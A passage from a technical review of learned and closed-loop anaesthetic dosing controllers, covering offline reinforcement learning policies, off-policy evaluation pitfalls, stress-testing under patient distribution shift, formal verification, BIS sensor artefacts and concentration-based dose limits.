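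| Correlation between agreement and death | +0.119 | −0.316 |

Patients whose clinicians happened to dose like policy A died slightly more often, and those whose clinicians dosed like policy B died less often. Much of the link between agreement with policy B and survival came from propofol doses. Neither policy had access to diagnoses, so both must have responded to signs of other illness in the readings.

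No patient received a dose from either policy, and the correlations don't show that policy B would save lives. Policy B learned to select doses associated with survival in the training data. Survivors in the test data would tend to have received similar doses even if the doses had not helped them. End-of-life care could add to this pattern. Clinicians may give dying patients more opioid for comfort, and policy B would learn to avoid such doses although they had not caused the deaths. Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge confounding and call their findings preliminary.

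The contrast between the policies is more informative because both used the same records and algorithm. Adding death to the reward reversed the link with mortality. A policy can look successful on a short-term goal while reproducing doses typical of patients who died. This could happen with a reward that counts only blood pressure, like the one Cai and colleagues used.

### How predictable anaesthetists are

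A simpler approach is to drop the reward and train a model only to predict what the clinician will do. Aubouin–Pairault, Alamir and colleagues (December 2025), in *How is remifentanil dosed without dedicated indicator?*, tried this with remifentanil, a drug whose effect anaesthetists have no generally accepted way to measure. Their models used the patient's characteristics, BIS, heart rate, arterial pressure and current remifentanil target to predict whether the anaesthetist would change the target within the next minute. The study covered 290 patients in Seoul and 541 in Grenoble.

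| | Seoul | Grenoble |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for increases | 76% | 71% (70% in the results table) |
| AUROC for decreases | 71% | 73% |
| Precision for increases | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| Precision for decreases | 4.4% | 1.7% |

AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a minute with a change above a minute without one, so guessing scores 50%. Precision is the share of predicted changes that happened. Precision is low partly because changes are rare. Anaesthetists raised the target in 2.8% of the Seoul periods and 1.1% of the Grenoble ones. In Grenoble, about 98 of every 100 predicted increases did not happen.

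Aubouin–Pairault and colleagues conclude that such a model could not run a closed loop directly. They built it to understand how anaesthetists adjust doses. The patterns were similar in both hospitals. Anaesthetists tended to raise remifentanil after one or two minutes of high or rising blood pressure, and to lower it after five to seven minutes of low, steady or falling pressure. The researchers plan to build these habits into a controller, which they expect medical teams to accept more readily than one based on a mathematical optimum. They also concede that direct imitation may not be best, because anaesthetists divide their attention between tasks and usually adjust the target in small steps.

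### Scoring a policy nobody has used

Off-policy evaluation estimates from old records how well a new policy would have performed. One family of methods, importance sampling, reweights the recorded cases so that those in which clinicians dosed much as the policy would have done count for more. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) has the formulas for the weighted version:

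w = product over all decisions of (policy's probability of the recorded dose / clinicians' probability of it)

estimated value = Σ(w × total reward) / Σw

If the policy would choose the recorded dose with a probability of 60% and clinicians with 30%, that decision doubles the case's weight. The clinicians' probability has to come from a model of their behaviour, and the remifentanil results suggest how rough such a model can be. Its errors also multiply over the course of an operation. If two four-hour operations each have a decision every minute, and the ratio of the policy's probability to the clinicians' is typically 1.05 in one and 0.95 in the other, the first gets about 27 billion times the weight of the second. A handful of operations can then determine the estimate.

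The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight given to each case, estimates how many equally weighted cases would provide as much information as the weighted data. In Rhee's stroke data it was about 94 of the 44,894 patients (0.21%), even though there were only two decisions per patient.

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the weights. It trains a fresh value network for the finished policy:

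Q(s, a) = r + γ·(average of Q(s′, a′) over the policy's own choices)

The estimated value of the policy is the average of Q over the patients' starting states. This estimate is less exaggerated than the values from training because the equation no longer uses the highest value. In Rhee's runs, the training values were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. Cai and colleagues used the method to estimate their policy's expected return at 73.1, against 59.1 for the anaesthetists. But the network must still extrapolate to doses clinicians rarely gave, and any confounding in the records biases its estimates. Fitted Q-evaluation produced the misleading advantage of 0.0101 in the stroke study.

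Frost and colleagues checked the method by training policies on insulin records from 30 simulated patients with diabetes, then running the policies in the same simulator to measure their actual returns. With the original timings, fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate. With records grouped into two-hour or four-hour intervals, it predicted that the new policies would achieve 1.5 to 3 times the return of the policy that had generated the data, but they actually did no better or worse. Frost and colleagues also reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline RL. Of these, 43 had resampled their data into time intervals, 45 relied entirely on retrospective scores, and three had tested a policy prospectively in people.

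A third option is to run the policy in a patient model learned from the records. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses this method alongside reweighting, fitted Q-evaluation and a combination of those two. Any errors in the patient model carry over into the policy's score. Retrospective scores have misled researchers in intensive care. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) describes a 2019 analysis of a sepsis treatment policy, which found that the policy's apparent superiority over clinicians was partly an artefact of the scoring.

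### Zero violations and no patients

*Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained on 614 episodes of propofol anaesthesia in burns patients aged 65 or over, from two American intensive-care databases. The policy adjusts the propofol rate and sets a rate for ketamine, an anaesthetic that also relieves pain. Its reward favours a mean arterial pressure of 65 to 90 mmHg, less inflammation and less propofol. The paper reports a hard safety violation rate of 0.0%.

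A hard violation is a dose above a fixed ceiling, which is 100 µg/kg/min for propofol and 20 for ketamine. The software cuts any higher recommendation down to the ceiling before counting violations. If the network recommends 130 µg/kg/min of propofol, the software reduces the dose to 100 and counts no violation. A program that picked doses at random would also score 0.0%. The score confirms that the limit works as programmed, but a dose within the limit can still be too high for a particular patient. With the Marsh model's constants, 100 µg/kg/min of propofol would eventually produce a concentration of about 3.7 µg/ml, which is 60% higher than the concentration that produces half the maximum effect at age 80 in the Eleveld model.

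Yuan and colleagues credit the conservative training penalty with effectively eliminating violations. Their own comparison contradicts this, because the version without the ceiling had the same penalty and broke the limits 4.2% of the time. Although the full policy never broke the limits, 2.1% of its actions were "unsafe" by a separate measure in the study, against 6.8% for a model that imitated clinicians. The policy also withheld its recommendation at 7.3% of decisions, when the data were sparse or its estimates too uncertain.

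The predicted benefits are large. Time in the target pressure range rises from 62.3% to 71.8%, and the share of patients who need a drug to raise their blood pressure falls from 27.0% to 18.4%. These predictions come from running the policy in a learned patient model. Their p-values reflect variation between simulated episodes, so they would be just as low if the model were wrong about ketamine. Such an error is plausible, because the patients who received ketamine had less inflammation beforehand, and 6.9% of them died in intensive care, compared with 12.1% of the others. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences but acknowledge that unrecorded ones may remain.

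Four off-policy estimates of the improvement over imitation range from 24% to 29%, and Yuan and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the gain is real. Zhao advises treating such agreement only as a diagnostic, because the methods share assumptions and can all be wrong at once.

The reward also contains no term for depth of anaesthesia, and BIS readings were available in only 41% of episodes. The policy uses 12% less propofol and adds ketamine, but the study can't establish whether patients would have stayed unconscious under it. Yuan and colleagues call for a randomised trial, with clinicians reviewing the recommendations, before anyone adopts the policy.

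## Testing a controller on patients unlike those it was trained on

Simulation is the safest way to test how a learned controller doses patients who differ from those in its training data. In anaesthesia, this difference, called distribution shift, can arise in three ways, and each needs its own test.

### Three kinds of shift

| What differs | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Patient characteristics | a controller trained on adults under 60 treats an 80-year-old | leave a whole age or weight group out of training, then test on it |
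| Drug response in patients with the same characteristics | two 50-year-old men of the same build need 2 and 6 µg/ml of propofol | hold age, sex, height and weight constant and vary only the hidden PK and PD parameters |
| The patient's state during the operation | bleeding, an incision, more remifentanil | change the simulated patient partway through a run |

Software can screen for unusual age or weight, which the anaesthetist enters before the first dose, but an unusual drug response appears only once the drug is acting. *Design of Cycles by Impulsive Feedback* (Medvedev, Proskurnikov and Zhusubaliyev, 2025) uses models of 48 real patients given the muscle relaxant atracurium. The speed at which these patients handled the drug varied almost twofold, and the steepness of the curve from concentration to effect varied fourfold, even though the models already scale doses to body weight. Some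 patients would have needed maintenance doses above 600 µg/kg, which an earlier analysis had judged infeasible. A tester who excludes such patients as unrealistic removes the ones most likely to expose a fault.

To test how a controller handles changes during an operation, a tester needs a simulator whose parameters can change during a run. To imitate bleeding, the tester might lower the central volume and the clearance an hour into the run. For added remifentanil, the tester can calculate the change in BIS from the equation that sums the two drugs' effects. Suppose propofol contributes 0.9 and remifentanil 0.1, which add up to 1 and hold the BIS at 50. If the anaesthetist then raises remifentanil until it contributes 0.4 and the controller keeps the propofol concentration the same, the sum is 1.3 and the BIS drops to 37 (with a Hill steepness of 2). To return the BIS to 50, the controller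 has to cut the propofol concentration by a third.

### A stress test in order

A random split of the data puts similar patients in the training and test sets, so it mostly measures how well the controller handles patients like those it was trained on. Leaving whole groups out of training is a harder test and can reverse a ranking of models, as it did for the pure network in Meir and colleagues' experiment with hybrid models. If a team adjusts the controller after seeing its results on a held-out group, such as 80-year-olds, it needs a new group for the final test.

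Next, the tester replaces the simulator with one built on different equations. Moving from Schnider's model to Eleveld's is a weak version of this, since the two share the same structure. A stronger version adds a mechanism that the training simulator lacked, such as the slowing of propofol's own removal in Padmanabhan and colleagues' equations. (Regulators have separate criteria for deciding whether a simulator is good enough to trust.)

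Tests should then vary the parameters together. In the delayed-feedback equation given earlier, the loop became unstable once K·T, the strength of the correction times the delay, exceeded 1.57. Suppose K·T is 0.6 for an average patient. Doubling the patient's sensitivity raises it to 1.2, and lengthening the delay by 60% raises it to 0.96, so the loop stays stable in tests that vary one parameter at a time. In a patient with both traits, K·T is 1.92 and the BIS swings more and more widely.

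*SENTIL* (2026), which describes a verification tool, tests a simulated insulin pump while varying seven parameters at once, including insulin sensitivity, stomach emptying, body weight and sensor noise. The requirement is a 99.9% probability that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 24 hours, and a probability below 0.1% that it falls under 60. The tool simulates 1,000 trajectories, but if a failure happens on average once in 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs will contain none. Simple counting requires about 3,000 runs without a failure to give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

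Testing ten values for each of seven parameters would require ten million combinations, so testers usually sample at random. Sampling each parameter independently produces combinations that may not occur in real patients. In the atracurium data, for instance, no patient combined a very steep response with fast handling of the drug. Sampling each patient's full set of parameters from real data avoids this problem, but 48 patients are too few to contain many rare combinations.

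A directed search finds rare failures faster than random sampling. Engineers call it falsification, because the program tries to prove a safety requirement false. The program scores each simulated run by how close it came to failing. If the requirement is that the BIS must not stay below 30 for five minutes, the program finds the highest BIS in every five-minute window of the run, takes the lowest of these values and subtracts 30. A negative score means that the BIS stayed below 30 for a whole window. A run that scores 2 came closer to failing than one that scores 12, so the program tries more patients and timings like those in the lower-scoring run. *In-Silico Functional Verification of Artificial Pancreas Control Algorithms*, by Sankaranarayanan, Bortz and colleagues, describes using a tool of this kind, S-TaLiRo, to simulate millions of patterns of meals and insulin doses. A failure found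 this way is definite, at least in the simulator. If the search finds none, the controller may still fail on a patient or timing that the search did not try.

Another approach is to divide the range of conditions into regions and make a statistical statement about safety in each, as *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) does for simulated glucose control. For propofol, this could produce a map of the ages, weights and sensitivities at which a controller stays within its limits. A hospital could act on the parts of the map that depend on age and weight, but not on those that depend on sensitivity.

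The last step is to add disturbances, preferably with the search varying their size and timing. In the 2026 study by Raymond and colleagues, each of the 1,000 simulated patients had a disturbance of 10 points from minute 10 to minute 15. This is a reasonable first test, but it doesn't cover an incision during induction or two disturbances in quick succession. The study also included no patients over 70.

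### Why averages hide the dangerous cases

Suppose a controller has an error of 3% in 95% of patients and 40% in the other 5%. Its median error is 3%, and its mean error is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 40, or 4.85%. A second controller has an error of 5% in every patient, so its median and mean are both higher. But at a BIS target of 50, the second controller keeps every patient within 2.5 points of the target, while the first leaves one in twenty at 30 or 70.

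Most of the comparisons between learned policies and PID controllers described earlier use medians, which would not reveal such a group. A report should therefore also give the error in the worst 5% and 1% of patients, the longest time any patient spent outside the safe range, and the worst patient's characteristics, so that others can repeat that run.

Raymond and colleagues show more than most studies by plotting the band that contains 99% of BIS values at each moment, but this can hide how many patients leave the band at some point. With 1,000 patients, ten are outside it at any one time. If a different ten were outside it at 20 separate moments, 200 patients would have left it at some point. The study also reports each patient's lowest BIS, which averaged 36.9 with a standard deviation of 2.5. The typical simulated patient therefore dropped below 40 at least briefly, although the average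 BIS later settled on the target.

### Policies that met their safety limits only in training

The most thorough test of learned dosing on unfamiliar patients comes from diabetes. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight "safe" reinforcement learning algorithms. These differ from ordinary RL in that they seek the highest reward subject to a limit on harm:

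maximise the expected sum of rewards, while keeping the expected sum of costs ≤ d

The cost at each step grows as glucose moves out of its safe range, and d is the limit the designer sets. Both sums are averages over the training patients, so meeting the limit for them does not guarantee meeting it for other patients.

The simulator covered type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. Each category included children, adolescents and adults, and running eight algorithms on each of these groups gave 72 experimental settings. Every five minutes, the policy could recommend a dose of insulin, a meal, both or neither, while background insulin followed a fixed plan. In each group, Kwon and colleagues trained the policy on one simulated patient for five million steps, then tested it on nine others for seven simulated days. They repeated everything with three random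 seeds.

A policy counted as safe if glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 80% of the time and a risk index, which gives more weight to dangerous lows and highs, stayed below 5. On average, seven of the eight algorithms met both limits on the training patients, with 83% to 89% of time in range. On the unseen patients, all seven missed both limits, as time in range fell to between 74% and 78% and the risk index rose to between 5.7 and 6.6. The eighth had already failed on the training patients, with 37% of time in range.

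Training on a single patient is an extreme way to imitate a shortage of data. Randomly varying the patients during training, as Schamberg and colleagues did for propofol, would probably narrow the gap. However, the test was mild in that the unseen patients in each setting followed the same equations as the training patient and differed only in their parameters.

### A filter that forecasts each dose

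Kwon and colleagues then added a filter between the policy and the patient, without retraining the policy. The filter uses a forecasting network made up of several neural ODEs, each predicting a possible course of glucose. The software fits a weight for each course to the patient's recent readings, so the forecast adapts to that patient. The filter's next step depends on the patient's current glucose.

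| Present glucose | Action of the filter |
|---|---|
| Below 60 mg/dL | steers the policy to rescue carbohydrate, such as 15 g, and no insulin, whatever the forecast |
| 60 to just under 80 | forecast check is off |
| 80 or above | forecasts glucose for up to two hours after each of the policy's preferred doses, and penalises doses that would take it below 80 or too high |

The check is off in the middle band because slight noise there made the filter overreact, for example by repeatedly recommending carbohydrate. The simulator blocks insulin when glucose is below 70, so protection is weakest between 70 and 80, where the patient is close to the limit and only a fixed rule discourages larger doses.

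Kwon and colleagues' main result is a gain of 13 to 14 percentage points in time in range for two strong algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lag. CPO restricts each training update to changes that should keep cost within its limit, and PPO-Lag raises the penalty for cost whenever the policy exceeds that limit. Gains of that size occurred only in type 2 diabetes with a pump.

| Setting | CPO with filter (gain) | PPO-Lag with filter (gain) |
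|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 85.5% (+4.7) | 85.6% (+8.1) |
| Type 2 with pump | 95.1% (+13.5) | 93.0% (+14.2) |
| Type 2 without pump | 80.0% (+5.2) | 81.8% (+4.5) |

The forecasting filter can only choose among doses the policy already favours, so it barely helped the algorithm that had failed in training. A simpler filter with fixed rules, modelled on commercial pumps, prevented more low-glucose events but caused more high-glucose events. For CPO in type 1 diabetes, low-glucose event rates were 12.4% without a filter, 5.5% with the forecasting filter and 1.8% with the fixed rules. The corresponding high-glucose event rates were 0.3%, 0.2% and 7.1%. The forecasting filter had the better overall balance, but someone mainly worried about low glucose might prefer the fixed rules.

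Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee based on the 10 mg/dL margin between the filter's threshold of 80 and the clinical limit for low glucose of 70. If the forecast overestimates glucose by no more than 10 mg/dL with a probability of, say, 95%, then a dose that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 with at least that probability. The margin is about twice the forecaster's overall error of 4.4 mg/dL, but in a separate breakdown by patient group, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL in adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 in children with type 1. The guarantee's premise is therefore unlikely to hold for those children. The filter also leaves some chance of giving a dose that fails the check, though the smallest penalty in the main experiments cuts the odds of such a dose about 150-fold.

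All these figures are averages over patients, and the published spread describes differences between training runs, not between patients. An average of 85% could mean that every simulated patient was near 85%, or that most did better and one did very badly.

### From insulin to propofol

This study's most useful lesson for anaesthesia is that a limit learned on one patient can fail on another. Nothing specific to glucose explains this failure, and propofol patients also differ in ways a controller can't observe beforehand. Researchers studying propofol could also use the test design with little change.

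The filter would need further changes, starting with its speed. Kwon and colleagues' simulator allows one decision every five minutes, whereas Raymond and colleagues' propofol controller acts every five seconds, 60 times as often. The filter made the insulin simulations take 33 to 41 times as long on ordinary processors, though better engineering could probably reduce this slowdown.

A lack of past readings is harder to fix. The forecaster adapts by fitting its weights to the patient's recent readings, but at induction no readings yet show how the patient responds to propofol. When the history is short, Kwon and colleagues' filter falls back on fixed rules. In anaesthesia, it would do so during the first dose, when a wrong drug model does the most harm.

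The insulin policy also receives the time and size of the next scheduled meal. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals could invalidate the forecasts. Most surgical stimulation is like an unannounced meal for a propofol controller, unless someone enters a warning.

The sensors also differ. A glucose sensor measures the quantity that can become dangerous, with some delay and noise, but BIS contains no direct information about blood pressure. A propofol filter would therefore need to forecast both BIS and blood pressure, which is far from working, since only one in eight alarms from Nagaraj and colleagues' pressure forecast was correct. A band in which the filter stops checking would also be riskier in anaesthesia, because a patient with low glucose can take sugar, but no drug in routine use reverses propofol.

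### Checking that more drug never predicts less effect

Some faults are easier to find by examining the network than by simulating patients. One such fault is predicting an effect in the wrong direction, as when one of Zou and colleagues' hybrid models predicted that carbohydrate would lower glucose. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, trained several networks on real patients' data and checked whether predicted glucose always fell as insulin rose. Networks trained in the standard way broke this rule even though they predicted accurately. The researchers then trained networks that obeyed the rule and were almost as accurate.

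For propofol, the requirement would be that the predicted BIS never rises when the dose does:

∂(predicted BIS)/∂(dose) ≤ 0 for every allowed input

Testing many inputs can miss a small region where the slope has the wrong sign. Developers can check the whole network if it is built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network consists of flat pieces, each with a constant slope. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) turns the search for a wrong slope into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. If the network fails, the developer retrains it with a larger penalty for wrong slopes and checks again until it passes.

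This check would catch a network that had wrongly learned from titrated records that propofol lightens anaesthesia, but not one that got the direction of the effect right and its size wrong. A network that predicts a fall of one BIS point from a dose that causes a fall of 20 would pass, and a controller that relied on it would give a large overdose.

### Reachability analysis

Related methods check whether a controller could ever bring a patient into a dangerous state. The simplest tests the network alone, checking that its output stays within limits for every input in a given range. Because it calculates with ranges rather than single values, it can overestimate how much the output varies. For example, a small network might compute 2·max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1), with x between 0 and 3. The first term lies between 0 and 6 and the second between 0 and 4, so the range calculation puts the output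 between −4 and 6. The true range is 0 to 2, because both terms depend on the same x. If the dose limit were 5, the network would stay within it, but the check could not confirm this.

Reachability analysis checks the controller together with a model of the patient. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes the forward version, in which software starts with a set of possible patient states, calculates every state the patient could be in after the next dose, and repeats. If none of these sets includes a dangerous state, the controller is safe for the period covered. The backward version starts from a target state, such as dangerously low blood pressure, and works out which earlier states could lead to it.

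Because the calculated sets must contain every possible state, they are usually too large, and the excess grows with each step. If each step widened the set by 1%, an hour of five-second steps would widen it about 1,300 times. Tighter calculations take longer, as *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) describes. Some crude methods assume that the controller might give its largest or smallest dose in any state. Larger networks are also harder to verify, so the glucose predictor in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) has only eight neurons in each of its first two layers.

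Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, avoided the growing sets with a proof that covers any number of doses. Their network doses the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys, every 12 hours. If the present concentration is c and the toxic limit is L, each new dose must satisfy:

c + (highest concentration the new dose adds) ≤ L

If the limit L is 20 mg/L, c is 12 mg/L and every 100 mg adds at most 1 mg/L, the largest allowed dose is 800 mg. The drug from earlier doses is already declining by the time of the next dose, so the same rule keeps the total under the limit after every dose. One program checks that the network obeys the inequality for every allowed input, and a proof assistant checks the proof that obeying the inequality keeps the total under the limit. The network has about 9,000 weights, ten times as many as Schamberg and colleagues' 2020 propofol policy,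 so size alone would not rule out a similar check for propofol.

The proof holds for a much simpler patient than a real one. Sirman and colleagues treat the body as a single compartment and assume that each patient's constants are known exactly and that the drug concentration is known at every dose. They model vancomycin as an oral drug, although hospitals give it intravenously for severe infections. As written, the total counts only the controller's doses, not drug already in the blood at the start. The check covers only white-cell counts from 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre, so a patient who recovers to a normal count of 6 thousand falls outside it. A network that gave almost no drug would pass the check. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats infections, since they built it to demonstrate the method.

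For propofol, an upper limit alone is even less useful, because the safest controller by that standard would leave the patient awake. Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2018) measured this conflict between safety and adequate anaesthesia in *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification*. They calculated the set of states from which some allowed infusion can still keep blood pressure within a limit. A PID controller chooses the dose while the patient is well inside this set, and a safety controller takes over at the edge. A learned policy could take the place of the PID controller.

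Nobody knows in advance how a new patient will respond, so Yousefi and colleagues used models from nine at-risk patients and allowed only doses that were safe for all nine. No simulated patient's blood pressure fell by more than the permitted 50%, but most could not complete induction because the most sensitive model limited every patient's dose. The researchers then discarded any model whose predicted pressure differed from the measured pressure by more than 17%. They also call this falsification, but here it means ruling out patient models. Readings from the first few minutes ruled out enough models for all nine simulated patients to reach a depth index between 40 and 60.

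This guarantee assumes that the patient's PK model is correct, that measurement noise never exceeds a known bound, and that one of the models matches the patient's pressure response. Yousefi and colleagues concede that the last assumption may be unrealistic. The limit also allows a 50% fall in mean pressure, which would take a patient who starts at 90 mmHg down to 45, far below the usual lower limit of 65. With stricter limits of 30% or 40%, some simulated patients could not complete induction even when the safety system had their exact models.

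## Faulty brain readings, dose limits and handover to the clinician

The tests and proofs described so far mostly treat errors in the brain reading as small random noise. In an operating theatre, the reading can also stay 20 points too high or too low for minutes at a time. A controller that receives only the reading cannot distinguish such an error from a real change in the patient, so a faulty sensor can make a well-designed controller give an overdose.

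### Why the BIS can be wrong

The monitor needs time to turn the EEG into a number. *Evaluation of Bispectral Index time delay* (2019) compared the expected and actual timing of BIS readings in 45 patients during induction. The readings lagged by an average of 30 seconds (SD 19), much longer than the manufacturer states. The expected timing was itself calculated, so part of the lag may be prediction error. *Time delay of index calculation* (2006) avoided this problem by feeding artificial signals into three monitors, including a BIS monitor, and found delays between 14 and 155 seconds. In the delayed-feedback equation given earlier, a correction strength of 0.2 per minute and a delay of 1.5 minutes gave a K·T of 0.3. Adding 30 seconds to the delay raises K·T to 0.4, just past the point at which the BIS starts to oscillate before it settles.

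Forehead muscles produce electrical activity that overlaps with the fast EEG waves of a waking brain, so tense muscles can push the BIS up. In 2003, Vivien and colleagues gave a muscle relaxant to 45 sedated intensive-care patients, and their average BIS dropped from 67 to 43 although the relaxant does not sedate. The opposite error, a low reading in an awake patient, is more frightening. In 2015, Schuller and colleagues paralysed ten volunteers without anaesthetic, and BIS readings fell as low as 44 while they were fully awake. At that reading, a controller with a target of 50 would have cut the propofol, and the patient could not have moved to warn anyone.

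Ketamine deepens anaesthesia but makes the EEG faster. When Hirota and colleagues added it to propofol anaesthesia in a 1999 study, the average BIS rose from about 44 to 59. A controller would respond by giving more propofol to a patient who had just received a second anaesthetic.

Older and critically ill patients often have weak EEG signals, which are harder to interpret, and children's EEG patterns differ from those of adults. In older patients, the BIS is also a poor guide to the danger from propofol. Yousefi and colleagues cite measurements in 12 patients aged 70 to 85, in whom propofol produced half its maximum effect on blood pressure at about 2 µg/ml, but half its maximum effect on depth of hypnosis at more than 7 µg/ml. An opioid, which these patients did not receive, would have lowered the second figure considerably.

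Sometimes the reading disappears. Van Heusden, West and colleagues describe a routine operation under closed-loop control in *Safety, constraints and anti-windup in closed-loop anesthesia*. After 14 minutes, electrocautery, which cuts or seals tissue with an electric current, interrupted the brain signal. At 27 minutes, the propofol syringe ran empty. They expect temporary hardware failures like these in most operations.

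### One false reading, step by step

*Safety Enforcement in Closed-Loop Anesthesia* (Hosseinzadeh, van Heusden and colleagues) gives the settings of a PID controller that has run in more than 100 patients. With these settings, for a man of 70 kg and 170 cm, the controller adds roughly 0.4 mg/min of propofol for each point the reading is above target, plus 0.17 mg/min for each point that persists for a minute. The first figure assumes that the printed proportional gain of 0.081 should be 0.81, because the printed value looks far too small next to the other two gains. Both figures leave out the controller's third term, which responds to the trend.

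The patient's drug concentration has been 3 mg/L for an hour, with a true BIS of 50. Drug concentrations follow the modified Marsh model, and the Hill curve has a steepness of 2. The forehead muscles then tense, and the displayed BIS climbs to 70 over 30 seconds and stays there.

| Time | Displayed BIS | Infusion rate | Extra propofol so far | Effect-site concentration | True BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
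| 0 s | 50 | 7.5 mg/min | 0 mg | 3.0 mg/L | 50 |
| 15 s | 60 | 12 mg/min | 0.5 mg | 3.0 mg/L | 50 |
| 30 s | 70 | 16 mg/min | 2 mg | 3.0 mg/L | 49 |
| 60 s | 70 | 18 mg/min | 7 mg | 3.1 mg/L | 48 |
| 120 s | 70 | 21 mg/min | 19 mg | 3.6 mg/L | 42 |
| 180 s | 70 | 25 mg/min | 35 mg | 4.1 mg/L | 35 |
| 300 s | 70 | 32 mg/min | 76 mg | 5.4 mg/L | 23 |

After five minutes, the patient has received three times the intended dose. If the muscles now relax and the display drops to 23, the controller still infuses 13 mg/min, well above the original rate, because its accumulated error outweighs its response to the new reading. The pump takes about three more minutes to stop.

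If the muscle activity had instead added 20 points to a reading that otherwise followed brain activity, the controller would have kept deepening the anaesthesia until the display showed 50 and the true BIS was 30. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could make the same mistake. The simulators described earlier add random noise to the readings, which largely averages out, but a muscle artefact does not.

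### When the index itself is learned

On 18 August 2026, the patient-monitor maker Masimo (2026) announced European approval of smartSedLine, a brain monitor with an AI-based index. The index is a new version of the company's Patient State Index (PSi) and keeps its 0 to 100 scale. Medical Device Developments reports that Masimo designed the new version to respond faster during induction and stay steadier when the EEG is weak, and that US clearance is pending. The report includes no figures for delay or error, which an engineer would need before connecting the monitor to a pump.

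Machine learning makes an index's errors harder to anticipate, although makers of older indices also fitted them to recordings and kept the formulas secret. If most of the lightly anaesthetised patients in the training data had active forehead muscles, a network could learn to treat muscle activity as a sign of waking. It would then give a low reading in a paralysed patient who was awake, as the BIS did in Schuller's volunteers. A steadier reading in frail patients may reflect better recognition of weak signals, or just heavier smoothing, which would make the index slower to show a real change.

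An update can also disrupt a controller tuned on the old index. *Technical and clinical evaluation of a closed loop TIVA system* describes a controller that sets propofol from Masimo's earlier PSi, together with muscle activity and other EEG measures. If a new index read five points higher than the old one in some older patients, holding it at 50 would take 11% more propofol on the curve used above, although neither the controller nor the patient had changed. The 2020 policy by Schamberg and colleagues uses the change in the reading over the past 30 seconds, so an index that responds faster would give it larger changes than it was trained on.

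The index name on a monitor may not identify which algorithm is running. *FDA clears pediatric Patient State Index for Masimo SedLine sedation monitoring* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026) reports that in July 2026 American regulators cleared a separate PSi algorithm for children aged four and older. Masimo calibrated it on children's EEGs and validated it on 169 patients. A controller that receives a PSi value therefore also needs data identifying the version that produced it. Before an update, developers could run stored EEG recordings through both versions and compare the results by age, drug and muscle activity. They would then have to repeat the closed-loop tests, because a recording cannot show how a changed reading would alter the next dose.

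### Signal checks and dose limits

The first safeguard is to reject bad readings. Monitors can report signal quality and muscle activity, and a controller can ignore the index while either is out of range. It could also compare the reading with the drug concentration predicted by the model. In the example above, the BIS rose 20 points in half a minute while the predicted concentration barely changed.

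But an incision can produce the same pattern. If the controller discarded every sudden rise, or every reading with muscle activity, it would miss some patients who really were waking. When a reading is suspicious, the controller should therefore pause further dose increases and ask the anaesthetist to check the patient, without assuming that the patient is deeply asleep.

Limits on the infusion rate are simple but usually set high. The controller in Hosseinzadeh's comparison is allowed to infuse up to 600 ml/h, or 100 mg/min with ordinary 1% propofol, because induction needs a high rate. Over five minutes, the faulty reading never raised the rate above 32 mg/min, so this limit would not have taken effect. A limit on total dose, such as 50 mg in any five minutes, would have taken effect after about 90 seconds. But it would also have blocked induction, which takes 77 mg or more within a few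 minutes, so a total-dose limit has to change with the phase of the operation.

### Limits on predicted concentration

A concentration limit takes account of the drug already in the body. If L is the highest plasma concentration allowed and Δt is the time until the next dose decision, the drug equations give the highest permitted rate:

u_max = V1·[(L − Cp)/Δt + (k10 + k12 + k13)·Cp − k12·C2 − k13·C3]

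The first term is the drug needed to reach the limit by the next decision. The other terms replace the drug that leaves the blood, minus what returns from the tissues. The pump gives the lower of u_max and the rate the controller calculates. The effect-site concentration follows the plasma concentration, so it stays below L too.

In the example, the plasma concentration reaches 4 mg/L after two minutes, when the fast and slow tissues hold about 2.9 and 0.5 mg/L. With L set at 4, the first term is zero, and the limit is:

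16 × (0.273 × 4 − 0.112 × 2.9 − 0.042 × 0.5) ≈ 12 mg/min

The controller requests 21 mg/min but the pump delivers 12, so the true BIS settles near 36 instead of falling to 23. The anaesthesia is still deeper than intended, but the patient is much safer while someone finds the fault.

Van Heusden and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) used a much wider range, keeping the effect-site concentration predicted by Schnider's model between 1.5 and 8 mg/L. In the example, a ceiling of 8 mg/L would not have limited the dose until more than eight minutes had passed, by which time the true BIS would have been about 12. A limit based on blood pressure is stricter. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues calculate that keeping the fall in pressure below 50% requires an effect-site concentration for blood pressure below 4.61 mg/L at ages 20 to 39 and below 4.13 mg/L at ages 40 to 59.

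A tight limit can underdose patients who need more drug than average. If a patient needs 5 mg/L for a BIS of 50, a ceiling of 4 mg/L holds the BIS at 61, where awareness becomes a risk. The brain reading is correct, but the limit prevents the controller from acting on it. The UBC group had such a patient, who roused after the first doses and again when the team inserted an airway. The predicted concentration reached 8 mg/L before the slow induction was complete.

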